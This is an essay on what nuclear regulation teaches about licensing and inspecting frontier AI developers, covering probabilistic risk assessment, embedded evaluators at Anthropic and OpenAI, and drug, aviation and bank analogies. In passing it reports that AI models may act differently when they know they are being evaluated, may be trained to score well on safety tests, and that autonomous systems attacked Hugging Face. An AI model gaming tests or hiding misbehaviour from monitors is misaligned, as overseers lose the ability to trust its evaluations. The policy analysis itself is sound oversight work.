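In 1986 the NRC set numerical safety goals for reactors. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of an early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of dying in an accident, so the goal was about 1 in 2 million a year. A second goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer for people nearby to 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other causes. These goals guide the NRC's decisions but do not replace the legal test of adequate protection.

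Deaths are hard to calculate, so the staff mostly use a simpler benchmark, a chance of core damage of at most 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If each of the country's roughly 95 reactors just met it, core damage would occur at one of them about once a century.

Engineers estimate these chances through probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens and multiply by the chance that the safeguards fail. The NRC's staff estimated the risk at Davis-Besse this way. A full assessment also estimates how likely radiation is to escape containment and how many people it would harm.

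The NRC published the first big study of this kind in 1975. Guerra and Khlaaf note that it relied on uncertain data about equipment and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts, and that the NRC moved away from it in 1979. The later Davis-Besse estimate left out the corrosion, which nobody at the agency knew about. These figures are therefore less reliable than they look, but they are still useful because a critic can challenge each step of the calculation, and engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail.

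Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for an AI model. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on safety tests, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests. The blogger aashishreddy points out that insurers could price nuclear risk partly because reactor designs were stable and past incidents provided data, whereas AI has no historical rate of catastrophes to start from.

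Tests are also less reliable for AI models than for reactor parts such as pumps, which work the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes research that found that AI models' awareness of being evaluated affects how they behave. A low rate of bad behaviour in a test may therefore not hold in normal use.

Evaluations can show whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, how often it misbehaves under particular conditions and how often the company's monitoring catches the misbehavior. But nobody knows how to combine these results into a yearly probability of disaster. Even METR's estimate of the speed of Anthropic's progress, which does not itself measure danger, was very uncertain. The team would not have been surprised if the true speed were 1.3 times or three times the old rate.

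When the AEC began to license private reactors, it too had no reliable accident probabilities, so it relied on several independent safeguards, strong containment and distance from cities. An AI regulator could likewise require safeguards and test each one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, suggests beginning with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents are allowed to do and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions.

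This approach relies heavily on personal judgement, and experts may disagree as widely as the AEC's advisers did over the Fermi reactor. Without agreed numbers, a regulator should at least publish the evidence and the disagreements so that outsiders can see the basis for its judgement.

### A licence for what?

An NRC operating licence covers one reactor at one site and names the company responsible for it. An AI regulator would have to choose which of several possible things to license.

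An AI regulator could license each model before release, much as the NRC certifies a reactor design, but a model's abilities also depend on the software around it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, says that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A check before release may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the recent attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model might also cause harm while only its developer's staff are using it.

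A licence for each large training run would resemble a reactor's construction permit. The regulator could intervene before the company had spent most of the money, and it could use the amount of computing, which is measurable, as the threshold for requiring a licence. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until the company has trained it, so the regulator would have to base its approval on the company's plans and promises.

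Data centres look like the part of frontier AI most similar to reactors. They are large, stay in one place and use a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. However, one centre may run thousands of harmless programs, and a company can move a dangerous model to another centre. Licensing the building would help the regulator monitor computing but would give it little information about how safely anyone used that computing.

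The company is the best choice for the main licence. A company licence can cover security, internal use and incident handling, and it does not lapse with every new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) already assesses companies as a whole, and is meant to be repeated at intervals whether or not they release anything. The blogger aashishreddy also favours licensing companies, arguing that nuclear rules target operators, not individual components.

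A regulator would rarely dare to revoke a company's licence, because doing so would stop all of the company's work. The NRC hesitated to shut down even one reactor, Davis-Besse. An AI regulator would therefore also need the power to pause a single training run or withdraw one model, and companies would have to tell it about their largest runs in advance. A company licence would still not bind people who had copied a model's weights.

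### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The NRC's resident inspectors, whose numbers grew after Three Mile Island, have similar access by law, because NRC regulations require a plant's owner to let them in immediately, on the same terms as regular employees. The table compares the inspectors with METR's team and with Transluce, a nonprofit research group that agreed to a pilot at OpenAI.

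| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to plant employees' | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors' | Selected models, tests and records |
| Length of stay | Permanent posts | Meant to be ongoing | Six weeks |
| Publication | The NRC publishes most findings | No company veto, but some redactions | Nothing on internal-only models, and some redactions |
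| Power to compel | The NRC can demand records, fine the owner or close the plant | None | None |

Anthropic has loosened its control over what METR publishes. Under older terms, it could veto METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. In METR's study of the pace of research, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, under the terms announced in October, Anthropic can remove only certain categories of sensitive information, though it decides what belongs in them.

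Redactions can still leave readers with very little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, especially for a company that worries about a race, but the redactions left the public to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. The 2023 RSIS commentary predicted that AI would need much less secrecy than the early nuclear programme because people already discussed its risks openly. People do discuss the risks openly, but companies hold much of the evidence.

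METR nevertheless disagreed with its host, which is good evidence that it made up its own mind. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

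Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of them have close social ties to staff at AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's willingness to disagree partly answers the worry about social ties. The concern about team size is fair. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff on the research-speed study at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Gyges is right about authority. An NRC inspector also cannot close a plant alone, but the inspector works for an agency that can.

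OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the evaluators and decides whether they may see more than the original terms allow. Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

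Evaluators also have limited access to OpenAI's internal messages and employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, which has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused.

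When James Creswell warned two NRC commissioners about the Davis-Besse reactor in 1979, he asked them to keep his name secret. An OpenAI employee with a similar warning would find it hard to speak to Apollo without the company knowing. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

Some AI companies pay their own evaluators, which is a problem. METR and Transluce accept no money from the companies for this work, though they use computing that the companies provide. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Reactor owners also pay for the NRC, but they cannot replace it.

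### Drugs, aircraft and banks

Other kinds of regulation are equally plausible models for AI. In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms", modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which lets companies sell a new drug only after they have tested it on patients and shown that its benefits outweigh its risks. Like a drug, and unlike a reactor, an AI model is a product that millions of people may use directly. But a trial with a few thousand patients can reveal a common side effect much more easily than a one-in-a-million disaster. A drug also treats particular conditions and does not change after approval, whereas a general-purpose model may change after release and has too many uses to test one by one.

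Aviation regulators handle the question of what to license well. The Federal Aviation Administration separately approves an aircraft's design, the maker's production system, each finished aircraft and the airline that flies it. Like the AEC, the agency once had a duty to promote the industry it regulated. Congress removed that duty in 1996. The agency also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, which failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators did not fully understand a new flight-control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. That failure is a reason to worry about letting AI companies choose their own inspectors.

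Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. Supervisors monitor a bank continuously, question its managers and demand records that standard forms don't cover, but they don't have to approve each new loan. Peter Wills has argued for supervising frontier AI developers in a similar way, and would also let the supervisor delay or reverse a model's release. Supervision suits companies whose products change every few weeks, and there are few enough frontier developers to make it affordable.

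Bank supervision has weaknesses that would matter for AI too. Supervisors usually promise confidentiality, so outsiders find it hard to judge whether they are strict enough. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said supervisors had watched individual banks and missed dangers that spread between them. AI also lacks measures as well established as those supervisors have for a bank's capital and losses.

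Nuclear regulation is the closest precedent for only some purposes. The AEC is the best guide to what happens when a government has to make a technology safe while using it to try to win a race. The NRC is the better guide to preventing disasters too rare and too serious to learn about by trial and error. Bank supervision is a closer precedent than either for the daily work of overseeing a few fast-changing companies.

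### Lessons that carry over

The NRC's long product reviews and numerical accident limits don't suit AI well, at least for now, but the lessons about how organisations behave apply much better. Officials who get credit for a technology's progress are likely to hesitate before stopping it, whether it is a reactor or an AI model, so Congress would still have good reason to separate decisions about promoting AI from decisions about its safety.

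A reactor owner can correct a design cheaply before construction, and an AI company can likewise change its plans most easily before a large training run. AI development also has a second important point, when the company first lets a new model work on its internal systems. A regulator that waited for the public release would be acting after both points had passed.

The AEC's handling of the Fermi reactor supports giving safety advisers a legal right to publish. The agency tried to keep its advisers' letter about the reactor confidential, and Congress responded by making such reports public. METR and Transluce have only the publication rights that AI companies agreed to give them. Congress could write a right to publish into law and let an independent official decide which details are too sensitive to release.

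Near misses are also worth sharing between companies. Operators at Davis-Besse found their stuck valve in time in 1977, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. AI companies have more reason to hide such incidents than the old electric utilities did, because they compete for the same customers. A regulator could make a catastrophe less likely, even without knowing its yearly probability, if it could compel all of them to report incidents and then pass on the safety lessons without the trade secrets.
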